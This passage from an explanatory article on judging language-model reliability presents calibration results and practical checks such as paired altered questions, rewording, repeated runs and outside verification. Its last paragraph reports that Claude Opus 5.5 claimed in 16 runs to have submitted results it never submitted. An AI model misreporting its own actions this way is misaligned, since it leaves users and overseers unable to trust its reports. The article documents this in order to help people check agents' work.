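| Model and setting | Ranges containing the true value | Median tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 3,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, very high effort | 97% | 47,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | 39% | 8,200 |
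| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking on | 38% | about 70,000 |

More reasoning helped Opus 5.5 a lot, but Qwen3.8 wrote even more and was still wrong most of the time. Telling three Claude models to widen their ranges didn't help either. Astra succeeded mainly by designing better experiments. For example, it heated the plate gently so the missing effect hardly mattered, and based its estimates on data the simulator could fit.

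At the default setting, Opus 5.5 also predicted a further measurement within its stated range in all of these runs, even though its estimates of the material's properties were often wrong. A test that scored only predictions would have missed these errors. The predictions were right, but the reasoning behind them would mislead anyone who relied on it for something else.

A fixed procedure may make agents respond more to evidence. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents explicitly revised their beliefs when they had to follow a protocol that linked every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence, but not when they only had to plan their work.

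### Checks for users and testers

Testers can pair a plain question with an altered version that has a different answer, and score the two separately. A combined score would have hidden the main result of the riddle experiment. Users can run a similar check on their own data by hiding familiar names. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names, the share of runs in which agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93% on ten tasks. If an answer changes when the names are hidden, the model was probably relying on what it had learned about those names in training.

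Rewording a question can expose a wrong answer even if the user doesn't know the right one. If a model answers no to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", at least one answer must be wrong, unless the two are equal. It is best to ask in separate conversations, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, so that the model can't match its second answer to its first. Rewording can also remove a misleading resemblance to a famous puzzle, as it did with the trivial logic puzzles. However, a model's answers may be wrong even when they are consistent with each other.

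Asking the same question several times shows whether a right answer was luck. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, the chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, in five runs and 89% in ten. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Althoubi measured this by the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical:

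$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them are $a$. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and the others "15" and "20", then $C$ is 12/30, or 40%. Turning thinking on in two Qwen3 models raised this probability on all five benchmarks, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models made fewer mistakes with thinking on, but the remaining wrong answers were more likely to match.

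Outside checks are the strongest because they don't depend on the model's judgement. A calculator can check a sum, tests can check a program, and Lean can check a formal proof. For other questions, it may be enough to look up the facts or redo one important calculation.

Asking the model to be careful is a poor substitute. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a group chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a survey of 2,400 customers that put a share of about 75% within a range only 0.06 percentage points wide. The standard formula for the width of a 95% range gives

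$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points, so the reported range was almost 60 times too narrow. The models nearly always spotted this when they saw the claim on its own. In the group chat, impossible statistics added about three quarters as much influence as valid ones.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models to verify the statistics, and they conclude that such instructions make models more distrustful in general rather than better at judging. That conclusion is too strong for Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, the instruction cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. Other models did worse, and prompts that helped with the car wash question also failed to help reliably elsewhere. A user can have a model examine each source in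 a separate conversation, where it is more likely to notice impossible figures. Any specific flaw it reports still needs checking, because all six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed this way.

Users should also check what an agent has done instead of relying on its account. In the study by Weston and colleagues, 33 of Claude Opus 5.5's 198 runs at maximum effort reached the conversation length limit and ended before it had submitted its results. In 16 of those runs it wrote that it had submitted them, and only the log of its actions showed that it hadn't.
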